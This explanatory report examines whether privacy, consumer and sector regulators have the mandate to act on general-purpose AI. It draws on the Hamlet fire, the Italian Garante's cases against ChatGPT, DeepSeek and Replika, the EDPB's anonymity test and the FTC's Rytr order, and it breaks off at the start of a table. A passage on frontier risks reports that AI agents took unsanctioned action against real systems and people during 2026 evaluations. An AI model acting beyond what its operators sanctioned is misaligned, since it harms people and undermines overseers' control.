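# Regulators with narrow legal mandates and general-purpose AI

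## What a regulator's mandate is and why general-purpose AI strains it

Many countries have no regulator specifically for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and rely instead on existing bodies: privacy authorities, consumer agencies, online-safety regulators, and the supervisors of banks, hospitals and other sectors. Each has a mandate, meaning the set of subjects, actors, places and measures for which a statute gives it power. A privacy authority, for example, can fine a company for mishandling its customers' records but not for selling them a dangerous toy. Legislators set most of these mandates before anyone had built a single program that could write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract, and regulators now have to work out whether their mandates cover such a program.

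*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 144 public bodies that appear in AI laws, guidelines and strategies in jurisdictions including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Of these, 31 were created for AI, 84 are older bodies that have since acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies that deal with AI as part of other work but have no formal mandate for it. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators. The twenty jurisdictions exclude the United States and China and were not chosen at random, so the proportions describe only those jurisdictions.

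### Why a regulator needs a power for every act

A public authority may do only what some law empowers it to do, whereas a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid. LSU Law's *The Delegation Problem* teaches American law students that an agency can exercise only the power that Congress gives it. The Philippine Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *G.R. No. L-29236* (1974), holding that an official must find a grant of power in the statute before using it, though the grant may be implicit in the wording. The court reversed the penalty in that case even though the company had manifestly failed to give the service that a responsible operator owes.

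Lawyers call the authority to decide a particular case competence. A court can annul a decision that a regulator made without it, even if the regulator's findings were sound. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, adopted rules that would have made television receivers restrict copying when a digital signal carried a code called the "broadcast flag". In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), the D.C. Circuit noted that a broadcaster could transmit without the flag, that a set could receive the signal with or without it, and that the flag had no effect until the transmission was over. Congress had given the FCC power over transmission but not over what a receiver did afterwards, so the court struck down the rules, regardless of their merits as a way to curb piracy. AI companies can bring such challenges too, and a court has already annulled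 a privacy authority's fine on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

A mandate breaks down into five questions:

1. Does the law cover this subject?
2. Does it cover this actor?
3. Is this the right authority for the place?
4. May the authority act before harm occurs?
5. Can its remedy (the order, fine or ban it may impose) reach the source of the harm, which for AI may mean the model itself?

The answer to the first question usually depends on a trigger, a fact that must be present before a law applies, such as the processing of personal data or a misleading claim to consumers. If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the case ends. If the answer to the fourth is no, the case must wait until after the damage has occurred, and if the answer to the fifth is no, the regulator can win but change little.

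### The inspector and the locked door

On 3 September 1991, a hydraulic line burst in a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, and sprayed fluid into the gas burners under a deep-fat fryer, starting a fire. Locked and blocked exits trapped the workers. Twenty-five people died and 56 were injured (North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, 2016, *Hamlet Fire Among State's Worst Disasters*). A government inspector had been in the plant every day to inspect the meat, and had even approved locking a door, supposedly to keep out flies (Sethi, 2025, *Broadening Slaughterhouse Inspections*). No worker-safety inspector had visited in the plant's eleven years.

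A regulator's mandate is limited by subject. The food inspector works for the Food Safety and Inspection Service, whose statutes cover meat, poultry and eggs that are unsafe, adulterated or wrongly labelled. Those statutes gave the inspector a reason to approve the lock on the fire exit, because it kept out flies that might adulterate the chicken, but no power to order it removed. Fire exits fall under workplace-safety law, which a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), enforces.

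The regulated actor was easy to identify in Hamlet, since the company was a food processor under one law and an employer under the other. Location determined who enforced workplace safety. American states may run their own programmes with federal approval, and North Carolina did, so the job fell to state officials. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, so an inspector could cite a blocked exit before a fire occurred. The citation addresses the hazard itself, whereas a food inspector's powers cover the product.

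After the fire, the two federal agencies tried to work more closely together through an agreement. Under OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1994), food inspectors would learn to recognise dangers such as blocked exits and report them to their headquarters, which would pass the reports to OSHA. Under the agreement, the inspectors were still "not agents of OSHA". Its replacement, OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), again asks food inspectors to refer serious hazards and again leaves both agencies' statutory duties unchanged. Agencies can agree to share information and training, but they cannot transfer powers to each other this way because those powers come from the legislature.

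There were two kinds of failure at Hamlet. The food inspector was present but had no power over the exits, which is a gap in mandate. The state's safety officials did have that power but never came. That is a gap in enforcement, where the law is adequate but the staff, expertise or will is missing. The two gaps look alike from outside because nothing happens in either case, so a regulator that would rather not act has every reason to blame its mandate when the problem is enforcement.

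The remedies also differ. Sethi wants Congress to widen a mandate by requiring food inspectors to enforce workplace-safety law in slaughterhouses. Enforcement, by contrast, depends on budgets and attention, and it can weaken even when the statute stays the same. Claims Journal (2011) reported that North Carolina's workplace inspections, twenty years after the fire, had dropped to about 4,500, the lowest figure since 2001. According to Sethi, OSHA received more than 100 complaints about meatpacking plants during the pandemic in 2020 and issued nine citations in response. More than two decades after the cooperation agreement, a government report found that the agencies had not fully carried it out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has since described little collaboration among the staff who know the plants.

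### What makes a general-purpose model hard to place

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, such as products that firms build with it. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the familiar example.

General-purpose AI gets its generality from how it is trained. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast this training with that of older systems, such as those that score loan applicants. The developer of a loan-scoring system starts from one task and from past cases with known outcomes, often works alongside the lender, and knows how the lender will use the result. A language model instead learns to fill in missing words across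 enormous quantities of text, and in doing so builds an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, see the resulting variety of functions, and hence of risks, as a core difficulty for regulators. PPC Land's *Managing multifunctional AI requires flexible regulatory approaches researchers say* reports that they compare such models to a Swiss army knife but find the comparison too weak.

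General-purpose AI has such varied uses that it strains mandates defined by subject. Among the examples Wang and colleagues give, children's stories raise concerns about suitable content for minors, legal documents about client confidentiality, computer code about software security, and hiring about discrimination. Each has its own body of law and its own experts, and a regulator with authority over one use may have none over another, even though the same model does both. Schwab and colleagues observe that where a country routes AI incident reports through an older regime, the duty to report still depends on the event legislators designed that regime to cover. An AI failure that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may therefore trigger no duty to report, however grave the result.

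The actor is even harder to identify. Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot. One company trained the underlying model, a second adjusted it for financial questions (called fine-tuning), a third built the application, and the bank put it on its website. The banking supervisor licenses the bank but may have no relationship with the company that trained the model, even though that company is best able to change it.

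Courts have trouble with such chains too. Under American product liability law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when someone else's finished product causes harm. This rule depends on being able to tell the component from the product. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alters the component, so a court must work out who changed what. Developers can also argue that they could not foresee every use, much as nobody holds a telephone maker liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. Wang and colleagues do not think this fully excuses developers, because a few firms keep access to the core of the system and decide how to release it.

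A developer can train a model in one country and offer it in a hundred others, and anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published by its developer. None of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax". Several authorities may also have a claim to the same case. European privacy law handles this by giving the lead on a company's cross-border data processing to the authority where the company has its main or only EU establishment.

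Regulators tend to direct remedies at the firms they already oversee. A banking supervisor can tell a bank to switch off its chatbot, but the underlying model stays unchanged in every other product that contains it. That is the right result if the fault lies in the bank's own set-up, but a fault in the model would remain in those other products.

Wang and colleagues think the law should target uses and consequences, where sector regulators already work, rather than models. They argue that a rule that fits every use has to ignore the details that make any particular use dangerous, which leaves it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would allow regulation of models if three conditions hold: rules aimed at uses are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of regulating this way exceed the harms. They have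 in mind cases such as catastrophic and irreversible damage, where a remedy after the event may be worth little. Their disagreement with those who want rules for models is therefore narrower than it first appears, and much of it concerns risks that no single use would reveal.

### The bodies that hold the mandates

Privacy authorities (called data protection authorities in Europe) act when somebody processes personal data. Consumer protection agencies act against traders that deceive people or treat them unfairly. Online-safety regulators oversee types of service, such as social networks and search engines. Whether their powers extend to chatbots came into question when xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Sector supervisors in finance, health or telecommunications have powers over the firms in their field, whatever technology those firms use. AI safety and security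 institutes test advanced models, mostly with the developers' consent. A dedicated AI regulator has a statute that explicitly covers general-purpose models. The main working example is the EU's AI Office.

Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, told a parliamentary committee that he expects regulatory capacity to stay spread across different bodies, each closer to the sector and type of AI it oversees (openparliament.ca). He suggested using online-harms law for AI products that people use in daily life. He treated emergency powers separately, as a response to a very different set of risks.

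The testing institutes can have expertise without power, the reverse of the position Hamlet's safety officials are in. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have a body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues call this a gap "in authority rather than in capability", in other words a gap in mandate. Their study could not detect gaps in capability, because it recorded the powers each body holds on paper and not its staff, budget or technical skill.

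### Frontier risks and non-personal data

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A general-purpose model can be far less capable than these, because generality refers to the range of tasks a model can do, not how well it does them compared with other models. Frontier risks are the severe risks that come with the most capable models, chiefly catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

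Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Building such a weapon has traditionally required rare expertise, restricted materials and coordination between specialists. Wang and colleagues describe the fear that a model could reduce the need for expertise by drawing together scattered scientific literature. The materials and laboratory work would still be obstacles, so the size of the risk depends on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge.

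Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' oversight and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Schwab and colleagues define it somewhat more broadly to include systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, even if someone could still switch them off.

Both risks raise a problem of timing, because a dangerous capability exists once training has produced it, before anyone has sold a product. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Unsanctioned action alone is not loss of control, which also requires that the operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system. But an older regulator usually starts from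 a deceived customer, or from a bank or hospital using the product, and these tests involved neither.

What a prohibition covers also affects when an authority can act. The authority can test for a forbidden capability before release, but a ban on a use or an outcome takes effect only after someone has misbehaved or been harmed. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern uses, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes.

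Data protection law does not cover non-personal data, which is information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Examples include the genome of a virus and the wiring plan of a power station. A model could explain how to make the virus more infectious without handling any personal data, even if its developer had trained it on text full of people's names. A privacy regulator might then have jurisdiction over the training but no obvious power to address the danger.

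## Personal data as the basis for acting

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, before generative AI had reached the public. The regulation applies to the processing of personal data and contains no rules on which capabilities a model may have. Privacy authorities were able to act early against chatbots because developers train language models on so much personal data.

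### How the law reaches a model

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being who has been or could be identified. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance to keep the national authorities consistent, splits this definition into two questions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The first is whether the information relates to a person, and the second is whether someone can identify that person. If the answer to either is no, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

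Information can relate to someone through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose or effect. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. People can also be identified without their names. On a street with many black suits and many dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" may describe only one person. A person is identifiable if anyone holding the data has means they are reasonably likely to use to single that person out. For the data to be anonymous, the chance of success must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. The same file can therefore be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for a research institute that receives it without the patients' names.

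Processing covers nearly anything an organisation does with data. Developers gather much of their training text by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, treat extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing those pages as processing whenever they contain personal data. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A developer that hires a scraping firm and gives it instructions is generally the controller, while one that acquires a finished dataset is responsible only for its own use of it.

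A controller needs a legal basis before it processes personal data. Consent is rarely practical for scraped text because the developer has no contact with most of the people in it. Private developers therefore usually claim a legitimate interest. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a conversational assistant can qualify. The personal data must also be necessary for that purpose, and it is not necessary if a less intrusive method, such as narrower scraping, would work equally well. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

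The rules are stricter for special categories such as health data, which nobody may process without a specific exemption. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a dataset collected in bulk contains even one sensitive item, this prohibition covers the whole dataset unless the collector can separate the items at the time of collection. Read literally, that would forbid a great deal of web scraping. The EDPB softens this by citing an earlier ruling that limited a controller's duty to what lay within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". That earlier ruling may protect developers who collect sensitive data incidentally and take steps to exclude it.

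Controllers must also tell people how their data is being used, but a public notice can be enough if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. A developer that scrapes twenty years of posts by perhaps millions of people may publish a notice on its website instead. A developer that fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people, and has their email addresses, must write to each of them.

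The accuracy requirement is harder to apply to a language model. The GDPR requires every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and a complaint to Norway's authority alleges that ChatGPT falsely accused a man of murdering two of his children. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, says compliance appears unattainable because developers can neither prevent such fabrications nor systematically correct them. She contrasts this with a May 2024 EDPB report, which said that the purpose of training ChatGPT was not necessarily to provide accurate facts and stressed that developers must explain how unreliable the output is. Warning users about unreliable output does little to help a person it falsely accuses.

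When an authority finds an infringement, it can fine the controller, restrict the processing or order the controller to erase data. If the unlawful part of a dataset cannot be erased separately, the EDPB thinks an authority may order the controller to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. To erase one person's data from a trained model, G'sell explains, the developer would in practice have to discard the model and train another without that data. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model, but it is uncertain whether this would satisfy the GDPR.

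### The Italian cases

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, blocked the chatbots Replika in February 2023, ChatGPT in March 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025.

The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that names, email addresses and partial payment card details might also have been visible. Press reports led the Garante to investigate, and it soon looked beyond the bug. Its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists four concerns from that time: that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, that it had no legal basis for training on that data, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing checked users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. On 30 March the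 Garante's president issued an urgent order that provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI took it offline there.

Less than two weeks later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April before ChatGPT could return. In substance, the nine required OpenAI to:

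- publish a notice explaining the training to users and non-users, and show it to users when they registered or next logged in;
- let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training, and let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
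- ask users their age at once, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May;
- run an information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, choosing legitimate interest as its legal basis. It was still researching how to correct false statements. For the campaign, OpenAI placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

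After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, the alleged infringements included failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and failing to prove that OpenAI had identified a legal basis before it began training. The Garante (2024) also cited a lack of transparency towards users and the absence of age verification. The law firm Lewis Silkin breaks the fine down into €9 million for unlawful processing; €320,000 for the unreported breach, which affected 440 Italian users; and €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, for not complying with measures the Garante had ordered in 2023. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign.

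ChatGPT went public on 30 November 2022, but OpenAI's data protection impact assessment was dated May 2023 and its assessment of legitimate interest November 2023. The Garante held that neither document proved that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before launch. It therefore did not have to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, which is the question that matters most to other developers. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. The court upheld OpenAI's appeal in March 2026, so the Garante has taken the decision off its website.

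On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what they did with personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked, and that existing users could still log in. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so the Garante rejected the companies' argument and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

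It found that the companies had failed to cooperate, published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, not given a precise legal basis for each activity, left people unable to exercise their rights properly, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and appointed no representative in the EU. None of these breaches concerned what the model could do. The order bound only the two companies, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so the order did not stop anyone in Italy from running a downloaded copy.

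Authorities outside the EU have acted on similar grounds. Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta in 2024 to stop training on its users' posts, and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission barred DeepSeek from operating until it changed how it processed personal data. Andrews notes in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the Korean authority may have had more leverage than its European counterparts because DeepSeek had appointed a representative in Korea and wanted to cooperate. The ban gave DeepSeek a reason to change its practices and a way to resume operating, as the Garante's conditions had done for OpenAI.

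Replika lets people create a virtual companion to serve as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In April 2025 the Garante fined its American developer, Luka, €5 million. According to the EDPB's summary, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by the time of the 2023 block, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The checks it added later were deficient. Luka appealed, and the Garante opened a separate investigation into how the underlying model was developed and trained.

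In these cases, the Garante has stretched its mandate furthest on age checks. It worried that children would read unsuitable answers, a concern about content that has little to do with personal data. It could act because a chatbot processes the data of any child who uses it, and the GDPR requires controllers to build suitable safeguards into their processing.

Press coverage prompted the investigations of ChatGPT and Replika, and a consumer group reported DeepSeek to the Garante, choosing Italy because the Garante had acted before. DeepSeek had released its first models in November 2023, but European regulators took little notice until its chatbot topped the download charts in January 2025. Lithuania's authority told Andrews that tracking every new AI product was "not feasible". Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said that authorities lack the time and resources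 to investigate everything new in addition to their ordinary GDPR work.

These statements include no figures for staff or budgets, so they cannot show how large the shortage is. They do fit the pace of the Italian cases, where nineteen months passed between the order and the fine for ChatGPT, and twenty-six for Replika. A wider mandate would not close this enforcement gap and might well make it worse. Sweden's authority does pay some attention to technical matters. It considers a product's capabilities when deciding whether the product deserves scrutiny, and usually looks into how the developer trained it.

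### When a trained model counts as anonymous

An authority can punish unlawful training without deciding whether the finished model contains personal data. European authorities have disagreed about that question, which determines whether the GDPR still applies to the model after training.

A trained model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its data well, and nobody can look up a person's entry in them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that these numbers do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people, and that storing a general-purpose model is therefore not processing personal data. Handling prompts and answers might still count as processing. In September the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position.

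The EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and researchers have recovered training data from some models. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or reconstruct parts of that data from the model's outputs (model inversion). Personal data can also appear by accident in an ordinary conversation. The EDPB's position is the stronger one. A person can be recognisable in a compressed photograph even though no single byte describes them, and a model can likewise contain personal data even though no single parameter describes anyone.

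Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain it, deliberately or not, by asking the model questions. The test takes into account all the means that somebody could reasonably be expected to use. The developer has to supply evidence, for example that it limited the personal data it collected and that the model resists known attacks. Some models automatically fail the test, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For the rest, the EDPB leaves authorities to decide case by case and gives no numerical threshold, which is why G’sell finds that its guidance offers developers little certainty.

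The result matters most when the original training was unlawful. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, the EDPB wants authorities to judge each case on its facts. The earlier illegality may count against a company that relies on legitimate interest, and an order to delete data would stop the company from using that data later. If a different company deploys the model, it has to make an appropriate check of where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

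If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in. The EDPB insists that developers must prove anonymity, and that authorities may still impose corrective measures for the original training. Those measures can include erasing the model, which is in tension with the statement that the unlawful training should not affect later use. The opinion does not resolve the conflict, but proportionality would make it hard to justify destroying a model from which nobody can recover anyone's data.

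A developer can thus take a model outside privacy law by removing personal data from it. This is a sensible incentive to protect privacy, but removing the data leaves the model's other knowledge unchanged.

### Models trained on proteins, code or synthetic data

Some models may never come under the law during training. The EDPB's two questions can be applied to three kinds of training data.

A protein sequence from a soil bacterium does not relate to any person. A patient's sequence might, if somebody could match it to the patient, since the EDPB counts genetic features among the attributes that can identify people. Databases may also include the names of the scientists who submitted the sequences, but a developer can usually delete these without making the model worse at predicting proteins.

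Source code can contain personal data. Programmers leave their names and email addresses in comments, and may carelessly leave customer records in test files. The history of who changed which line could also relate to a programmer if an employer used it to judge performance, just as a service record can relate to a mechanic. If the developer does not handle the personal and anonymous parts of a dataset separately, the EDPB would treat the entire dataset as containing personal data.

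Synthetic data is data that a program generates to stand in for real data, and the EDPB recommends that developers consider using it instead of personal data. Whether it is free of personal data depends on where it comes from. Arithmetic problems produced by a simple program contain no personal data. But if a program that invents patient records was trained on real ones, the training itself processed personal data, and the output might reproduce a real patient's details.

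If a developer removes all traces of personal data from its training data before training a model, the anonymity test in Opinion 28/2024 does not apply, because the opinion covers only models trained on personal data. The developer would still have GDPR duties if it offered the model to the public through a website with user accounts.

| GDPR rule | Training on data about no identifiable person | Running a service with accounts and stored prompts |
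|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Not needed | Needed for account details and for prompts about people |
| Notice | Nobody to inform | Users must receive a privacy notice |
| Accuracy | No duty, even if the model gets its proteins wrong | Applies to information about identifiable people |
| Objection and erasure | No right to have anything removed from the model | Users can seek erasure of their own data |
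| Breach notification | Theft of the model is not a personal data breach | A leak of users' chats is |
| Orders by the authority | None over the dataset or the model | The authority can restrict the handling of users' data |

A developer might therefore have to report a leak of its customers' email addresses to the privacy authority but have no duty to report the theft of a model that can design toxins.

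### Power over data and power over capabilities

Few general-purpose language models are trained this way. OpenAI told the Garante that its training data came from the public internet, licensed sources, its users and the trainers it employed. *Caught in the web*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, observes that scraping the web will almost invariably collect personal data. A chatbot then collects more every time somebody describes a health problem or a quarrel with their boss. Privacy authorities therefore have some power over nearly every large chatbot. Because such an authority can suspend a service and may in principle order the deletion of a model, it might seem able to deal with a dangerous model by finding a data infringement and acting on that.

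However, a data protection authority's measure has to fit the infringement. The factors the EDPB lists for choosing a measure include the risks to the people whose data is involved, the gravity of the infringement, the feasibility of the measure and the volume of personal data. The list is open-ended, but the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon does not arise from the developer having copied personal data without a legal basis. A developer that fixes the data problem is also entitled to continue. None of the nine conditions for ChatGPT's return concerned whether it could write malware or explain how to culture a pathogen, so a model that did both could have met them all. A developer could also breach the GDPR by scraping poems to train a model that writes only harmless verse.

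A model's capabilities matter to data protection authorities in some cases. When weighing a developer's legitimate interest, the EDPB takes into account that a model might produce deepfakes or unmask anonymous writers, and the UK privacy authority's inquiry into Grok also concerns images of real people. In these examples the harm comes through personal data, because someone's face or writing is used against them. An engineered virus would infect people whether or not they had ever posted anything online. To extend data protection law to that risk, an authority would have to treat the whole population as affected by the processing, and neither the EDPB's guidance nor the Italian decisions go that far.

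Privacy authorities' current mandate could shrink. The law firm SKW Schwarz reported in July 2026 that EU negotiators were still discussing the GDPR parts of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, and that the talks had touched on the concept of personal data. A narrower definition would remove some datasets and models from these authorities' jurisdiction without making them safer.

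In *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, Mazur finds that the EU's AI Act leaves privacy authorities' GDPR powers intact but relies mainly on a separate supervisor, the AI Office, to oversee general-purpose models. The Act does not directly ensure that a privacy authority and the AI Office notify each other when they open cases about the same model, and she suggests making this notification mandatory.

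## Deception and unfair practice as the basis for acting

A model trained only on protein sequences may fall outside privacy law, but once its developer sells it, consumer law applies to the sale. The main consumer agency in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gets its broadest power from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 is not limited to particular technologies or to cases involving personal data, so the FTC can pursue a seller of AI on the same grounds as a seller of vitamins.

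### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers choose or do. The company's motive is irrelevant. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not need to find anyone who was actually misled.

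Advertisements can make both express and implied claims. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) explains that the FTC may read an implied claim directly from an advertisement only if the claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the advertisement that way. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about central characteristics such as performance, health or safety. Vague praise that nobody takes literally is lawful puffery, and Sayyed puts the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" in that category. By contrast, a company that says its software detects weapons needs evidence for the claim, and small print does not make a false headline lawful.

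Unfairness requires no statement at all. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The word "likely" in the unfairness test allows the FTC to act before anyone has been hurt. The test can also cover harm that criminals inflict, if a company's carelessness let them in. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to pursue the hotel group Wyndham for unfair practice over its poor security, after hackers broke into its computers and took the payment details of more than 619,000 guests.

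### The Rytr case

Rytr, a company in Delaware, sells subscriptions to an AI writing tool. The tool once had a feature that wrote customer reviews from a few words typed in by the subscriber. The FTC filed a complaint against Rytr in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five cases. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that the reviews often contained specific and important details that had "no relation to the user's input". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month. The FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

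The FTC charged that Rytr acted unfairly by offering a service for writing reviews and testimonials. It also relied on an old doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a business that gives others the means to mislead the public itself violates Section 5, even if it never communicates with the people they mislead. Rytr settled without admitting liability. On 16 December 2024 the FTC voted three to two for a final order that barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. Rytr could go on selling the rest of its writing tool.

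The two dissenters were Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they objected mainly that the majority had alleged only potential injury, had not properly weighed the tool's benefits, and had not alleged that Rytr itself misrepresented anything. Ferguson added that the same theory would also apply to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since people can use these for false advertising. He also warned that the theory could exceed constitutional limits on regulating the tools people use to speak.

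Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent. They were the only commissioners left, as the President had removed the Democratic members and Holyoak had moved to another post.

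The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory. A supplier may write deceptive marketing material for a seller to use, a product may be inherently deceptive, or a supplier may know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of these. Rytr had written no marketing material for its customers. Its tool could produce an honest first draft, and a product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive. Rytr's records showed that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. The unfairness charge also failed, because the complaint showed neither that injury was likely nor that it outweighed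 the benefits of a time-saving tool.

For general-purpose models, this reasoning rules out most liability for what users do. A model that can write both recipes and phishing emails has legitimate uses, so it is not inherently deceptive. Its developer also rarely writes its customers' advertisements. Liability would therefore depend on what the developer knows. If a developer's monitoring shows that an account is running an investment scam and the developer keeps serving it, the FTC could bring a case. But the user has to be violating Section 5, which governs commerce. A developer could know that a customer was designing a pathogen for an attack and still fall outside the doctrine, because the customer is not deceiving anyone in a market.

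The best argument against cancelling the Rytr order is that Rytr's tool differed from a pencil in two ways. On the FTC's account, the tool invented details that would mislead shoppers, rather than just recording what the user wanted to write. Rytr also stayed involved after the sale, unlike a pencil maker. It processed every request, kept records and could have limited how many reviews one subscriber could generate. Nobody can honestly review ten thousand products in a month, so those records came close to giving Rytr "reason to know".

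The FTC might have argued unfairness better by following Wyndham. The practice to weigh in that case was running a hotel business with poor security, so the FTC did not have to show that hotels do more harm than good. Against Rytr, it could have weighed the benefits of offering unlimited reviews, which are slight, rather than those of the whole writing tool. Ferguson and Meador were right that the complaint lacked evidence that the reviews were published. That is a reason to cancel this order, but a weak reason to assume that a company never has to guard against misuse it can see. The argument for such a duty is much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes the weights cannot see how they are used.

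The cancellation reflects the agency's own reading of the statute, which later commissioners could abandon. The FTC remained interested in fake reviews. Reed Smith reports that about half an hour after announcing the cancellation, the FTC said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews.

### False claims about AI products

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a dual approach in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but continues to bring cases about what sellers claim those products can do. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the settlement with accessiBe, and CFO Dive reports how much Air AI's operators will actually pay.

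| Seller | What the FTC alleged | Money |
|---|---|---|
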